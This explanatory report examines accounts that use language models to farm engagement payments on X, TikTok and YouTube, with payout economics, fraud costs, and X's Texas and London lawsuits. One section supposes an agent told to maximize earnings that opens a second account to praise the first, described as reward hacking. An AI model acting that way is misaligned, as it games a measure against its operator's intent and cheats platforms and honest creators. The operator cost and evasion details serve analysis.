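# Language model accounts that farm engagement payments on online platforms

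## Paid engagement and the automated accounts that exploit it

Engagement farming means producing posts, or fake reactions to posts, mainly to collect payments that depend on engagement. Platforms measure engagement in views, likes, replies, shares and viewing time, and several large platforms pay users according to these measures. One person can now use language models, which are programs that generate text in answer to a prompt, to run many accounts that compete for this money.

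A typical account of this kind replies to strangers on X, formerly Twitter, all day. When someone posts about a new piece of software, for example, the account replies with a bland comment and a question, so that the person will feel obliged to answer. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, complained about such replies and learned that the programs behind them are called "reply guy tools".

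The operator of an automated account, meaning the person or group who set it up, may be paid by X or by companies with products to promote. X has shared revenue with popular accounts since 2023, and companies pay accounts with large followings to promote their products. Promotion seems to have been the more common aim in July 2026, when X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. This is based only on a statement by Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, reported in Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (2026). Bier said that most of the accounts were posting about AI to grow and attract promotion offers from AI companies.

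### What the schemes pay for

A pay-for-engagement scheme ties an account's pay, in money or tokens, to the engagement it attracts. The simplest form is a share of revenue. X's early scheme, described in its *Ads Revenue Sharing* terms, gave paying subscribers part of the income from advertisements shown among the replies to their posts. To qualify, they needed 500 followers and five million impressions within three months, an impression being one display of a post to one user. X later gave weight to impressions in the main feed from verified users, whom X's *Creator Revenue Sharing* defines as people who pay for a subscription. X closed that scheme on 7 September 2026. Its replacement, described in X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, pays only for original posts and excludes anything "created or posted using automated means".

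YouTube pays creators from subscription income as well as advertising. It divides a pool of subscription income according to how long members watch and how many videos they view, then gives creators 55 per cent of the amount credited to long videos and 45 per cent of the amount credited to Shorts, its short format.

With a creator fund, the platform first sets aside a sum and then distributes it to creators. TikTok launched one in 2020. Pappas (2020), in *Introducing the $200M TikTok Creator Fund*, promised $200 million to American users over the following year, and a week later put the expected figure at more than $1 billion within three years. But creators told Fortune (2023) that they received "mere pennies" for videos with hundreds of thousands of views. TikTok began replacing the fund in 2023 and settled on the Creator Rewards Program the next year. The program is open to adults with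 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days (TikTok, 2024). Only videos longer than a minute qualify, and more views bring more money, as Social Media Today noted at the launch.

Crypto businesses also reward engagement through "information finance", or InfoFi, in which they give users points or tokens for posting about their projects, usually on X. The tokens are worth whatever buyers will pay for them. Product Hunt's *REPLAI GUY* advertises a browser extension that uses a language model to draft replies on X and pays its users in cryptocurrency for promoting projects. The listing is evidence that somebody built such a tool, but its nine followers hardly suggest that people used it.

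Moltbook is a discussion site meant for AI agents, with humans as spectators. The site does not pay for posts, but outside developers wrote software that scans it for posts containing a command in a fixed format and credits tokens to the accounts that posted them. Accounts receive these tokens whether or not anybody reads the posts, whereas the other schemes tie payment at least loosely to an audience.

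Operators can also profit indirectly. An account that has qualified for payments is worth money, and Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has documented a trade in such accounts. An operator can also hire the account out for promotions, as Bier believed the operators of the reply accounts hoped to do. These indirect rewards matter for policy because the platform does not control them. Even if X stopped paying for replies, it would find it harder to stop an AI company from paying an account that had become popular through replies.

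### Why paying for a measure invites its manipulation

All of these arrangements except the Moltbook one share a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once an authority uses it for control. The usual summary is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

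Platforms want to reward posts that people value, but they cannot observe value, so they count views. As long as nobody gains much from a view, the count is a fair guide, because the usual way to get many views is to post something that many people want to see. Once platforms pay for views, writing better posts still raises the count, but it also becomes worthwhile to provoke quarrels, copy videos that have already succeeded elsewhere, or have ten accounts reply to one another. Operators will favour whichever method takes the least money and effort per counted view, which is seldom good writing.

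Suppose an essay takes a day to write and draws 100,000 views, while a program that costs its operator perhaps a few dollars to run posts a thousand replies that draw 100 views each. A scheme that pays only by view count pays the same for both. If the operator then opens nine more accounts, each with the same results, the operator earns ten times as much as the essayist, and the platform has a million views that provide very little evidence of what its users like.

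At the 2023 launch, BGR's *Twitter Finally Started Paying Creators* warned that X was encouraging people "to generate engagement at all costs", since every reader who opened the replies to join an argument would see more advertisements. Three years later, Bier was publishing internal data that, according to Indicator, confirmed the scheme had rewarded provocation, content theft and misinformation. Bier also cancelled payments to accounts that only re-posted other people's images and videos, according to The Desk (2026).

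Goodhart's law describes a tendency that is stronger when a measure is easier to fake, so a platform can respond by counting something harder to fake. X now counts an impression only if it comes from a paying subscriber and at least half of the post is visible on the screen, and it counts each account once per post. This makes fake views more expensive but not prohibitively so, because operators can buy subscriptions too. In 2024, Sherwood News' *Elon Musk didn't rid Twitter of bots* described a method that began with buying a subscription. The operator then had a model post frequently and interact with other automated accounts and popular users, and collected a share of the advertising revenue.

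Operators can farm engagement payments without a language model, by copying and pasting posts. Torpey (2026), in *Elon Musk's X Sues Bitcoin Account Network It Says Farmed £207,000*, reported that X had sued the alleged operators of a cluster of Bitcoin accounts in the High Court in London. X accused them of running Sybil accounts (many accounts secretly controlled by one operator) and collecting payouts on copied posts and manufactured engagement.

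### What a language model adds to an older trade

Older spam software repeats fixed text. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) examined a program sold for use on X. The buyer connects a set of accounts and enters keywords, and the accounts then fill searches for those keywords with nearly identical advertisements for betting or sexual services. The advertisements can bury a conversation, but the program cannot take part in it. Because the text repeats, a platform that has identified one copy can search for the rest.

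A language model writes each reply to fit the post it answers, so replies differ and matching text against known spam finds much less. The change in how accounts make money matters more. A betting advertisement needs only one reader in many thousands to follow a link, even if it annoys everyone else. An account paid for engagement needs ordinary people to look, answer and come back, and fixed text is bad at getting them to do so. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) cites earlier work to argue that X's revenue sharing inadvertently gave bot farms an incentive, while language models cut the cost of a convincing account to near zero. "Near zero" describes only the text, since operators still have to pay for subscriptions and replace suspended accounts.

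### Three degrees of automation

Elmas uses the word "bot" for any account that is partly or fully automated. That definition suits a study of public suspicion, but it doesn't distinguish accounts by how much a human decides, which matters here.

At the lowest degree of automation, a person picks the conversation, asks a model for a draft and posts it. The browser extension on Product Hunt works this way, by its own description. X's new rules, read literally, might exclude such posts from payment because a machine created the text. Bier's complaint about the 42,000 accounts was narrower and concerned replies made "without a human in the loop".

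In a scripted pipeline, the operator writes a program once that finds posts on chosen topics, sends each to a model with an instruction, and publishes the response without anyone handling individual posts. The bot researcher Kai-Cheng Yang and a colleague studied one network that shows how little supervision this can involve. According to Sherwood News, they found the accounts because some had published a chatbot's standard refusal, saying that the request violated OpenAI's content policy, which anyone reading the posts before publication would have caught. The accounts also behaved similarly, with about half their activity in replies, a third in reposts and the rest in original posts. This network predated X's payments and promoted three suspicious websites, so it illustrates the technique but not the payment motive. Promotional videos from VNXNet, apparently a Vietnamese business, illustrate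 that motive by showing a person scrolling through dozens of subscribed accounts run with generative AI and displaying what each has earned. These figures come from a vendor and may be exaggerated.

The language model agent has the highest degree of automation. It is a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions with little or no human approval of each one. "Chooses" means only that the model's output determines what the program does, such as which topic it takes up, whom it answers, and whether it drops a tactic that has stopped working. The operator may supply only a goal and a password.

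Accounts run by a human editor, a script or an agent can look identical to readers, who see only a name, some text and a time of posting. The prompt, the script and any record of human approval stay on the operator's computer. A stray refusal in a post makes a careful human editor unlikely, but either a script or an agent could have published it. Fast adaptation doesn't reliably distinguish them either. Bier told X users that one spammer had changed method 40 times in six months, each time after X had blocked the previous one. An agent revising its own tactics could have done that, but so could a diligent programmer, and Bier evidently had people in mind, since he joked about hiring the spammers.

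Even the simpler question of whether a machine is involved at all has become hard to answer. Yang, who helped build Botometer, a public service that scores accounts for signs of automation, told Sherwood News that before 2023 looking at an account was usually enough, but "nowadays it's really hard to tell". Elmas cites survey and experimental work in which people did poorly at the same task. In October 2026, X began requiring accounts it had flagged to pass a test of humanness, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). Passing shows that a person was available to take the test, but not who or what writes the posts.

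Most of the evidence about paid engagement concerns hand-posted text and scripted pipelines. It comes from sellers' advertisements, platforms' announcements of removals, lawsuits and the occasional blunder, all of which expose operators and their tools. To show that an agent decided what to post, an investigator needs the logs or a site built for agents. Operators may also have little reason to use agents, since replying to strangers with a pleasant remark and a question takes little discretion, and a script is cheaper and more predictable.

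### Who is seeking the reward

People who say that bots "chase" engagement can easily confuse two claims. The first is that operators use models to produce posts that earn them money. The second is that the models themselves seek rewards, meaning that they choose actions because those actions raise a measured reward, whether or not they serve the reward's intended purpose.

There is plenty of evidence for the first claim, of the kind a fraud investigator would collect, such as payout records, shared bank accounts and advertisements for the software. X pays only people who complete an identity check and connect a payout account, so there should be a person behind each payment, though the name may be borrowed. The number of reply accounts, even if it is 42,000 or more, has no bearing on the second claim, because a model instructed to write engaging replies will do so, and those replies are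 evidence only of its instructions. To test whether the model itself leans towards the reward, researchers could keep the instructions fixed, change what earns the reward, and see whether the model's behaviour follows. They could also train a model on likes or sales and examine what it does afterwards.

Willison (2024) described automated accounts on Bluesky, a rival of X, that "respectfully disagree" with strangers, apparently to goad them into argument. Bluesky then offered no way to earn money from a following, so an outsider could easily mistake this behavior for a desire for attention in the model itself. A Bluesky user who had watched the replies change over time suggested that a maker of such tools was testing and improving its product. This is a guess, but it explains why the accounts would seek attention without payment, and it doesn't require the model to have a motive.

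The separation is less clear with agents. Suppose an operator tells an agent to earn as much as it can, and the agent opens a second account to praise the first, which the operator neither suggested nor wanted. The model chose this method to pursue the operator's goal. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measured reward in a way its designers did not intend. It can happen even if the model has no general tendency to seek reward, because the operator specified what to maximize but not how.

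The remedy depends on whether the operator or the model is seeking the reward. If operators are seeking it, cutting the payment or making it harder to collect should drive many of them away, and their models will stop posting when they leave. If training has given the model a tendency to seek the reward, that tendency would remain after the payment ended. It would also be present when the model is used for work unrelated to engagement farming, where a platform's payout rules could not affect it.

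## How payout rules make automated accounts profitable

Operators who farm engagement for money will stop when their accounts cost more than they bring in. When that happens depends partly on the operator's costs, some of which language models have cut, and partly on the platform's rule for calculating payouts from engagement.

### Dividing a fixed pool

Many schemes use a pro-rata pool, a fixed sum that the platform divides among accounts in proportion to each one's share of total counted engagement. If the pool is P, one account's engagement is e, and the engagement of all accounts together is E, the account receives:

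P × e / E

YouTube divides the advertising revenue from Shorts in each country by share of views. In its example, a pool of £90,000 covers 100 million views. A video with one million of those views gets 1 per cent of the pool, or £900, and its creator keeps 45 per cent of that, or £405.

Now suppose the account adds f fake views and the platform fails to notice. The account's payout rises to:

P × (e + f) / (E + f)

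Every other account's payout is multiplied by E / (E + f), because the same money is now split across more views. The platform still pays out P, so the cheat's whole gain comes from the other accounts' payouts.

In a hypothetical case, a pool of $1,000,000 and a billion impressions give a rate of $1 per thousand. If operators add 100 million farmed impressions, the rate falls to about 91 cents, and an honest creator with 10 million impressions receives $9,091 instead of $10,000. The creator could easily attribute this cut of about 9 per cent to a bad month. The operators collect about $90,900 between them. A second batch of 100 million would add only about $75,800, because each batch also lowers the rate paid on earlier ones.

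Honest growth dilutes a pool in the same way. TikTok's Creator Fund paid American creators a fixed total of about $550,000 a day, however many there were. Tubefilter (2022) reported that the fund's payments to Hank Green, a popular video maker, had fallen from 5 cents per thousand views in 2020 to 2.5 cents. According to Engadget's *Why TikTok stars are criticizing its creator fund*, Green blamed the growing number of creators who shared a "static pool of money". A creator who saw only the falling rate could not have known whether growth or fraud had caused it, because both enlarge E.

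Operators run many accounts because one account can reach only so many people, and because a suspension does less damage when the earnings are spread out. Splitting the same engagement across ten accounts does not itself increase the total payout, since the formula pays in proportion to engagement.

Fake accounts can be profitable on a subscription service even though each one has to pay the subscription fee. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) proves this in a model where each user pays a fee of 1 and the platform passes on a fraction α to artists according to their share of all plays. Suppose a bot plays only its operator's songs, and plays k times as much as the average user. On a large service it brings the operator roughly α × k, which exceeds its fee once k is greater than 1/α. If the platform passes on 70 per cent, the bot has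 to play about 1.4 times as much as an average user, which is easy for a program that can play music all night.

The fraud works because heavy use by one subscriber draws money that other subscribers paid in. Ghosh and colleagues cite Michael Smith, a musician whom American authorities charged in 2024 with using more than a thousand bot accounts to stream AI-generated songs. According to the court documents, Smith collected over $10 million, and each bot brought in more than its subscription cost. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that detecting suspicious activity under this payout rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Platforms can still catch many cheats because not every case is that hard, and other payout rules would make this kind of fraud unprofitable.

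### Fixed rates and prizes

A platform that pays a fixed rate per view bears the loss from fake views itself. At $1 per thousand views, 100 million fake views cost it an extra $100,000 and cost honest creators nothing. Unlike under a pool, each additional fake view earns the operator the same amount, but the platform has a direct reason to look for fakes. A platform that pays from a pool spends the same amount on payouts whether or not it looks for fakes, although it may eventually lose creators and advertisers if it doesn't.

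TikTok now pays 40 cents to $1 per thousand qualified views, up from 2 to 4 cents under its old fund, according to Soundstripe's *How Much Does TikTok Pay Per View in 2026?* Soundstripe sells music to video makers and relies partly on what creators report, so these figures are rough. The rate is also not entirely fixed. A TikTok spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the fund's successor calculated rewards from "average gross revenue and qualified views", which suggests that creators earn less if advertising income falls.

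Prizes create a much sharper incentive than a shared pool. X's *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026) offered $1 million for the top article of a single pay period, judged mainly on impressions in paying subscribers' home feeds. Suppose the leading article had 50 million such impressions and the runner-up 45 million. The runner-up would gain nothing from four million fake impressions but $1 million from slightly more than five million. Those five million would earn about $5,000 in the illustrative pool. The writer pushed into second place would bear the whole loss. Leaderboards such as those of Kaito, an InfoFi company, spread the prizes more widely but also reward an account for overtaking the one above it.

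Entry requirements have a similar effect on smaller accounts. X now admits an account to its rewards program only if it has had 500,000 home-feed impressions from verified users in the past 90 days, not counting impressions on replies. From February 2027, YouTube will share Shorts revenue only with channels that have had 10 million qualified views in 90 days. Fake views are worth most to an account just below the threshold. But a high threshold also makes it harder for operators to spread earnings over many accounts, because each account has to qualify separately.

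### The operator's break-even point

Let R be what an account will earn by payday, and s the chance that it gets there without being suspended. Before then the operator spends t on text, a on obtaining the account, m on its subscription and b on bought engagement. On average the account makes money if:

s × R > t + a + m + b

Dividing both sides by s gives the payout that each surviving account must bring in:

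R > (t + a + m + b) / s

Suppose an operator spends $2 on text, $5 on the account, $8 on a subscription and nothing on bought engagement, and half of the accounts survive. Each surviving account then has to earn $30 for the operator to break even. If the operator paid a writer $100 instead of using a model, each would have to earn $226. If the operator kept the model and the platform caught nine accounts in ten, each would have to earn $150. Making the model's text even cheaper would hardly matter, since free text would lower the break-even payout only from $30 to $26.

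Accounts that survive can go on earning, which helps the operator. If the chance of surviving each pay period stays the same, the operator has to replace only the fraction 1 − s of the accounts each time, and the condition becomes:

s × R > t + m + b + (1 − s) × a

With the subscription at $4 a fortnight, the break-even payout in the example drops to $17.

To be eligible for rewards on X, an account needs at least a Premium subscription, which starts at $8 a month. X pays every two weeks, with a minimum payout of $30. How long automated accounts survive is less certain. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts bought fake engagement on seven platforms in late 2025 on behalf of a NATO research centre in Riga. When they checked the accounts that had delivered it five weeks later, X had removed 82 per cent of those on its platform. If X removed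 the same share of the remaining accounts each day, about half would have lasted two weeks.

Accounts that deliver likes in bulk are probably easier to catch than accounts that post. X took down only two of the four posting accounts that the researchers set up, and did so after two months. Four accounts are too few to give a reliable rate. TikTok removed 4 per cent of the fake accounts in five weeks, so suspensions would add very little to an operator's costs there.

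### What language models make cheaper

Language models mainly reduce the cost of producing posts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote posts from instructions in a spreadsheet, another service made the pictures, and a commercial tool published the results. After the initial setup, the system ran on every platform in the experiment without human help. They also found that €10 would buy thousands of AI-generated images or hundreds of videos.

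Models may also raise s by making automated accounts harder to recognise. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied discussions on cybercrime forums and found that people running bots and spam websites had adopted generative AI partly to disguise the patterns that platforms search for. The technology did not replace older tricks, and forum members still advised beginners to grow an account by hand at first, then automate it gradually with random delays.

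A better model doesn't change the price of a subscription or help an operator pass the identity check that X requires before paying. An operator with many accounts needs many willing people or borrowed names to pass that check, and must also make the accounts appear to belong to different people on different devices. Since January 2026, Hughes and colleagues have seen more discussion of phone farms (collections of real handsets) and residential proxies (which route traffic through ordinary home connections). Both get around platforms' restrictions on devices, and both cost money for every account or handset.

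The effect of machine-written text on R is uncertain. The best large comparison is of Grok, X's built-in chatbot, which replies publicly when users tag it. In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. They compared Grok's replies with people's replies in the same threads, excluding opening posts because those attract far more attention. Grok's replies received an estimated 8.3 per cent fewer likes and 37.5 per cent fewer replies than people's did.

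Migliarini and colleagues suspect that people respond less to Grok because it has a neutral tone and no social identity. A disguised account need not have either trait. Grok is also openly a machine, and it usually posts to answer someone's question, so its reply may end the exchange. A reply farm's operator can have the model pose as a person and end its posts with a question. Even if those posts lost the same share of replies as Grok's, the operator would need only 1.6 times as many posts to make up the difference, which adds little expense when the text costs almost nothing.

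### What fake engagement costs

Bought engagement, the b in the formula, is very cheap. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 bought 156,000 fake views on X, or about 6 cents per thousand. A mix of likes, comments, views and followers cost more on X than on the other platforms, but the price of views had fallen since 2024. A bare X account cost little more than one cent, though it would lack the followers and verified owner that an account needs to be paid.

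Only 43 per cent of the fake engagement bought on X was still there four weeks later. If views disappeared at the same rate, a thousand views that lasted four weeks would cost about 15 cents.

At the illustrative rate of $1 per thousand views, a cost of even 15 cents would leave a large profit if the platform counted the views. X tries to exclude fake views by counting only those from paying subscribers in the home feed, once per post. The cheapest subscription is $3 a month, so at that rate a fake viewer has to supply 3,000 counted views a month to cover its fee. The operator's accounts would together have to publish 100 posts a day for it to view. Above that number, each fake viewer makes a profit, but it also keeps viewing the same small group of accounts, which should make it easier to detect.

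Similarly, X requires an account to have 500 verified followers to join its payout program. An operator who supplied them all would pay at least $1,500 a month in subscriptions. The same followers could follow all of the operator's accounts, so the cost per account falls as the farm grows.

Cheap views can help an account sell advertisements even if they earn nothing under X's payout rules. A company deciding whether to pay the account for a promotion may look only at the public counter, see 156,000 views, and have no way of knowing how many came from subscribers.

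For the NATO study, Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined cryptocurrency addresses where sellers of fake engagement had received the researchers' payments. The address that received the most money had taken in about $265,000 over 26 months, in 681 payments averaging $390. Another had received about $124,000 in 1,307 payments averaging $95. These are minimum figures for the sellers' income, since they may well use other addresses too, but they suggest that orders are typically small.

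### What operators earn

Reliable figures for the operators themselves are scarce. The broadest evidence comes from Hughes and colleagues, who studied a collection of forum threads about AI that ran to July 2026, sorting the threads by computer and reading several thousand closely. They found that language models were used mainly in "passive income" schemes and petty fraud, such as filling websites with machine-written articles to earn advertising revenue. These schemes typically earned very little per unit, and many stopped paying soon after they became popular.

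People who ran such websites had complained since 2024 that their income was falling, partly because Google had begun to answer searches with AI summaries. Many responded by using language models to produce more pages. Others generated and sold e-books. These schemes could become profitable by earning a tiny return many times over, though often they made only a few hundred dollars a week. Most still involved tedious editing and copying by hand. One forum member, discussing a successful AI-generated influencer, bet that 4,995 out of 5,000 imitators would fail.

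This is indirect evidence about paid engagement on X or TikTok, because most of the schemes earned money in other ways. The forums are also open to anyone, and operators with a profitable method have good reason to keep it secret. Still, Hughes and colleagues argue that they would have expected a market in tools and services to appear on the forums, as it had with earlier methods, if the tools had transformed these businesses. Earnings were also low, as one would expect in a business that anybody can enter.

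Suppose a thousand farmed impressions cost 50 cents to produce, including the losses from suspended accounts. As long as the pool pays more than that per thousand, someone can profit by farming more. In the illustrative pool, new operators would keep joining until honest and farmed impressions together reached two billion and the rate fell to 50 cents. Half of the impressions would then be fake, honest creators would have lost half their income, and the last operators to join would only just cover their costs.

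If a better model cut the cost to 10 cents, the same process would continue until the total reached ten billion impressions, nine billion of them farmed. In practice, platforms remove accounts and change their rules long before that, and operators differ in skill. But farming can be enormous even when each operator earns little, and cheaper text may increase the volume of fake engagement far more than anyone's income.

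## Automated replies and fake engagement on X

X has twice sued people for farming its payout scheme, and its court claims describe individual operations in much more detail than forum threads do. It also removed large numbers of automated accounts in April and July 2026. The evidence for those removals is mostly a few short posts by Nikita Bier, and many of the accounts were apparently not run to earn payouts from X.

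### The Texas lawsuit

On 22 May 2025, X filed a lawsuit in a federal court in Texas against eight Vietnamese men and 25 people it had not yet identified. Law360's *X Corp. v. Thang et al* (2025) lists the case as 4:25-cv-00546, before Judge Reed O'Connor. X relied mainly on RICO, an American law against organised crime that lets a successful claimant recover three times its losses.

The men allegedly worked from an office in Hanoi, according to The Independent's *X's 'Creator Revenue Sharing Program' gets 'totally pwned' by Vietnamese click farm*. X said they had used stolen identities to set up a network of profiles and used software to publish "computer-generated content" on them. The profiles liked and reposted one another's posts so that X would mistake them for popular creators and pay them. X compared this to churning, in which a stockbroker makes pointless trades in a client's account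 to earn commission.

X had begun to pay for reactions from other premium subscribers, and an account had to subscribe before it could earn, so every profile in the scheme could both earn money and supply reactions that counted for the others. Suppose that 100 such profiles each post 50 times a day and view every post by the other 99. Together they would produce about 15 million impressions a month for $800 in subscriptions. A network of 200 would pay twice as much but produce four times as many impressions.

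Whether such a network makes money from its own views depends on X's rate. Indicator's *X tries to undo its monetization mess* noted in July 2026 that the formula was still secret, but The Independent cites an estimate of about $8 per million impressions. At that rate the 100 profiles would earn only about $120 a month, and the network would need nearly 670 profiles to break even. Each would then have to view more than 33,000 posts a day, which should attract attention. But the estimate probably averages in many impressions from non-subscribers, which earned nothing, so subscribers' views were probably worth more. The fake reactions may also have helped the posts reach real subscribers, since ranking systems usually treat early reactions as a sign of interest.

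Stripe, X's payment processor, sent the payouts to accounts at two other payment companies, PingPong and Payoneer. X said that the money then passed through at least 125 American bank accounts opened with stolen identities. More than 1,700 transfers took it on to nine Vietnamese banks, where the men held accounts in their own names. The men used other people's names on X, but collecting the money exposed them, because PingPong and Payoneer gave X's investigators the identity documents for the accounts. X did not say how much the group took in total.

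X did not clearly allege that the group used a language model. "Computer-generated content" could mean text from a language model or from a program that fills in templates. Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Sues Vietnamese Men in RICO Suit Over Bot Manipulation* (2025) quotes the complaint as referring to "computer bots and other tools", which is no more specific. The best clue is the name of a script the group allegedly sold, the "XGPT Tool". It suggests that the script used one of OpenAI's GPT models, or at least that the sellers wanted buyers to think it did.

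X said that the group had advertised this script to tens of thousands of people on YouTube, TikTok, Telegram and other services, and had taught buyers how to collect payouts themselves. Selling a very profitable method this way is odd, because every buyer who succeeds competes with the seller for the same payouts. Perhaps the group found selling lessons steadier work than farming, or expected X to block the method soon.

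The Independent could not reach the defendants, and the press seems to have reported only on the filing. These are therefore X's allegations, and it is unclear whether a court has ruled on any of them.

### The London lawsuit

X filed a second, smaller claim in the High Court on 17 September 2026 against two men, Vivek Kumar Sen and Zamyang Sherpa, and against unknown people who allegedly controlled other accounts. According to Torpey, X said that six accounts had collected at least £207,384 (about $278,000) from its revenue-sharing scheme. The accounts had joined the scheme between August 2023 and February 2026.

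The accounts posted bitcoin news, such as the latest remark by the bitcoin investor Michael Saylor, much of it in capital letters under the word "BREAKING". Several posted the same red price chart and asked readers to like it if they were not selling. X said the accounts published identical or nearly identical text within minutes of one another, and in one case within 11 seconds. They also liked, reposted and answered each other's posts. Three supporting accounts replied to the posts with words such as "Massive" and "Bullish" and then reposted them.

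If each of the nine accounts viewed every post by the others, a post would gain only eight impressions, which would earn almost nothing at any plausible rate. Unless the network included many accounts that X did not list, nearly all of the paid engagement must have come from outsiders, probably real subscribers who follow bitcoin. The fake replies would then have served mainly to make the posts look popular and perhaps to raise their ranking. This differs from the operation X described in its Texas complaint, where it said the engagement did not really exist.

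The sum also casts doubt on the estimate of $8 per million impressions. At that rate, the six accounts would have needed about 35 billion impressions to earn it, or nearly a billion a month for three years. They probably earned a much higher rate, which would make sense if an unusually large share of their readers paid for X.

X said that Sen and Sherpa ran several accounts so that they would still be paid if it restricted one. Sen received the payouts for three of the accounts and Sherpa received those for the other three. One payment profile was in a third name, "Stefan Mann", but its bank account and email address were allegedly Sen's. X also said that the accounts shared devices and browser cookies, and that some of their subscriptions had billing addresses in Delaware although both men lived in Lancashire.

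Sen allegedly had other plans for making money from engagement. X quoted a message in which he asked to buy someone else's account and suggested continuing the conversation elsewhere because he did not want to "get in trouble for something X doesn't allow". X also accused him of selling engagement manipulation to other users. If so, both lawsuits concern people who farmed payouts and sold others the means to do it.

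X does not mention a language model in its description of the London network, and the operators hardly needed one. A person can copy a headline into a second account in 11 seconds, and a simple scheduling program can do it faster. CFi.CN's *马斯克X胜诉比特币刷量机器人 警告诈骗者勿惹X* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, calls the network's accounts bots, but it describes the same mutual liking, reposting and replying.

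The copying may help explain why X could bring this case, because near-identical posts made seconds apart are easy to find and show to a judge. An operator who had a model reword each headline would remove that evidence, though not the shared devices or the bank accounts. Court cases may therefore overrepresent crude operations and understate how many farms use language models.

CFi.CN reported that the court gave judgment for X on 20 November 2026, after neither man had filed a response. This was a default judgment, given without a trial, so the court did not test X's evidence. The men had seven days after receiving the judgment to apply to have it set aside or changed. The court left the amount for a later hearing, so £207,384 is still X's own estimate.

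X is also claiming at least £75,000 for investigating the network and shutting it down, more than a third of what the accounts allegedly earned. At that cost, a lawsuit makes sense only against large operations whose owners X can identify, not against thousands of accounts that each earn a few hundred dollars.

It is not entirely clear who lost the £207,384. In its claim, X describes the payout pool as finite, which suggests that other creators bore the loss, and X would have to decide whether to pass on anything it recovers. X also complains that the accounts harmed its own business by filling users' feeds with poor content and making the scheme less attractive to honest creators.

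The London case also allows a rare check on Bier's public statements. On 18 August, the day X suspended the accounts, Bier, apparently describing the same network, wrote that one operator was running more than ten profiles and had drawn more than $250,000 over two years. The formal claim a month later gave a similar sum, but it named two defendants and nine accounts, with enrolments going back three years. English courts require claimants to sign a statement that they believe their facts are true, so X had more reason to be careful in the claim than Bier had in a post.

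### The April suspensions

Such posts are almost the only source on the removals of 2026. In early April, users reported that their follower counts had suddenly dropped and familiar accounts had vanished. Bier then announced that X was identifying and suspending 208 bots a minute, and that the rate was rising. *X may continue its ban wave* (2026), a blog post by a developer who makes tools for X users, dates the start of the wave to about 3 April, with especially heavy suspensions on 5 April.

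A rate of 208 a minute comes to about 300,000 accounts a day. Bier did not say how long X sustained that rate, so the total cannot be calculated. It is also unclear whether the figure included accounts that X blocked soon after they were created, which would have had little time to reply to anybody. The drop in follower counts shows, independently of X's claims, that X removed many accounts that had been following people, but it cannot confirm the rate or show that the accounts were automated.

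Bier addressed the motive only indirectly. On 28 March, a week before the wave, Bier had said that Japan suffered more reply spam than any other country and that "foreign monetization groups" were targeting it. The developer suspected that X was mainly suspending accounts of this kind, but also wrote that nobody had established the cause. "Foreign monetization groups" could mean people abroad who reply to popular Japanese posts to collect X's payouts, or people selling something. A language model would help someone who writes no Japanese, but Bier's remarks, as the blog post relays them, do not mention one.

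### Replies aimed at advertisers

X was more specific about the 42,000 reply accounts it removed in July. Bier accused most of them of posting "thought-leadership slop" to win promotion work from AI companies. The claim that they used chatbots is credible, since Willison had already found businesses selling tools for this. But X did not publish any of the replies or explain how it distinguished chatbots from simpler scripts. At the April rate, X would have suspended 42,000 accounts in less than three and a half hours, so the July removal matters more for the kind of account than for the number.

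Ending X's own payouts would not have removed this reward. X could forbid such promotions, much as it banned apps that reward users with crypto tokens for posting. But a company can pay an account privately, and X may never find out.

Suspension may hurt operators who sell promotions more than those who farm payouts. X pays every two weeks, whereas an account may need months of replies before anyone offers to pay it for a promotion. If X caught 10 per cent of the remaining accounts each week, about 81 per cent would survive for two weeks, but only 6 per cent would survive for six months. An operator would have to start roughly 15 accounts for each one that lasted six months, and promotions on that account would have to cover the cost of them all. Cheap generated text lowers that cost, but the operator still loses the followers of each suspended account.

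Suspension also hurts spammers more when X acts sooner. Bier said that X now took 12 to 18 hours to respond to a new method, and that under the old Twitter the same problem "would fester for months". Search Engine Journal published these posts alongside Bier's description of the spammer who had changed method 40 times in six months, or once every four or five days. If each method had lasted 18 hours, the spammer would have had a working one for only 30 of about 180 days.

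The true figure is probably higher. Bier was describing X's current speed, and X may have been slower at the start of the six months. The 12 to 18 hours may also count from when X notices a method, rather than from when the spammer starts using it. A spammer who continues after X has blocked 40 methods presumably earns enough between blocks to make it worthwhile.

This spammer may have been in a different business from the accounts posting about AI. Bier identified the operation by its stock phrase, "This guy is a great trader", followed by an arrow pointing down. The phrase seems meant to send readers to someone who sells trading tips or runs an investment scam. If so, the money came from the people who followed the arrow, not from X's payouts or an AI company's marketing budget. Posting the same phrase in many replies also doesn't require a language model.

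### Grok on both sides

The evidence that spammers used Grok comes from a brief exchange. A user told Bier that many of the spammers had recently been using "some kind of grok reply", and Bier answered that X had blocked "the Grok one" the day before. Search Engine Journal took this to mean that spammers were using Grok to write and post replies at scale, which is the natural reading. They may instead have been tagging Grok in public so that it would answer under its own name, which would have required no text of their own. Bier did not say which method they used or how many accounts were involved.

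If Grok did write the replies, X may have been able to catch them more easily. Grok's developer and X have the same owner, so X could in principle compare suspicious replies with Grok's recent output. X can't do this for text from OpenAI's models or from a model that an operator runs at home. Blocking Grok would have cut off that source of text, but the operators could have switched to another model.

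About a week before the July removals, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that X was also using Grok to find accounts that solicit engagement, so that X could drop them from the payout scheme. A model can do this reasonably well from the text alone. The bitcoin network's request for likes, for example, is easy to detect whether a person or a program wrote it.

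The reply accounts are harder to catch with this kind of check. A bland comment that ends with a polite question does not openly ask for anything, and plenty of real people write that way.

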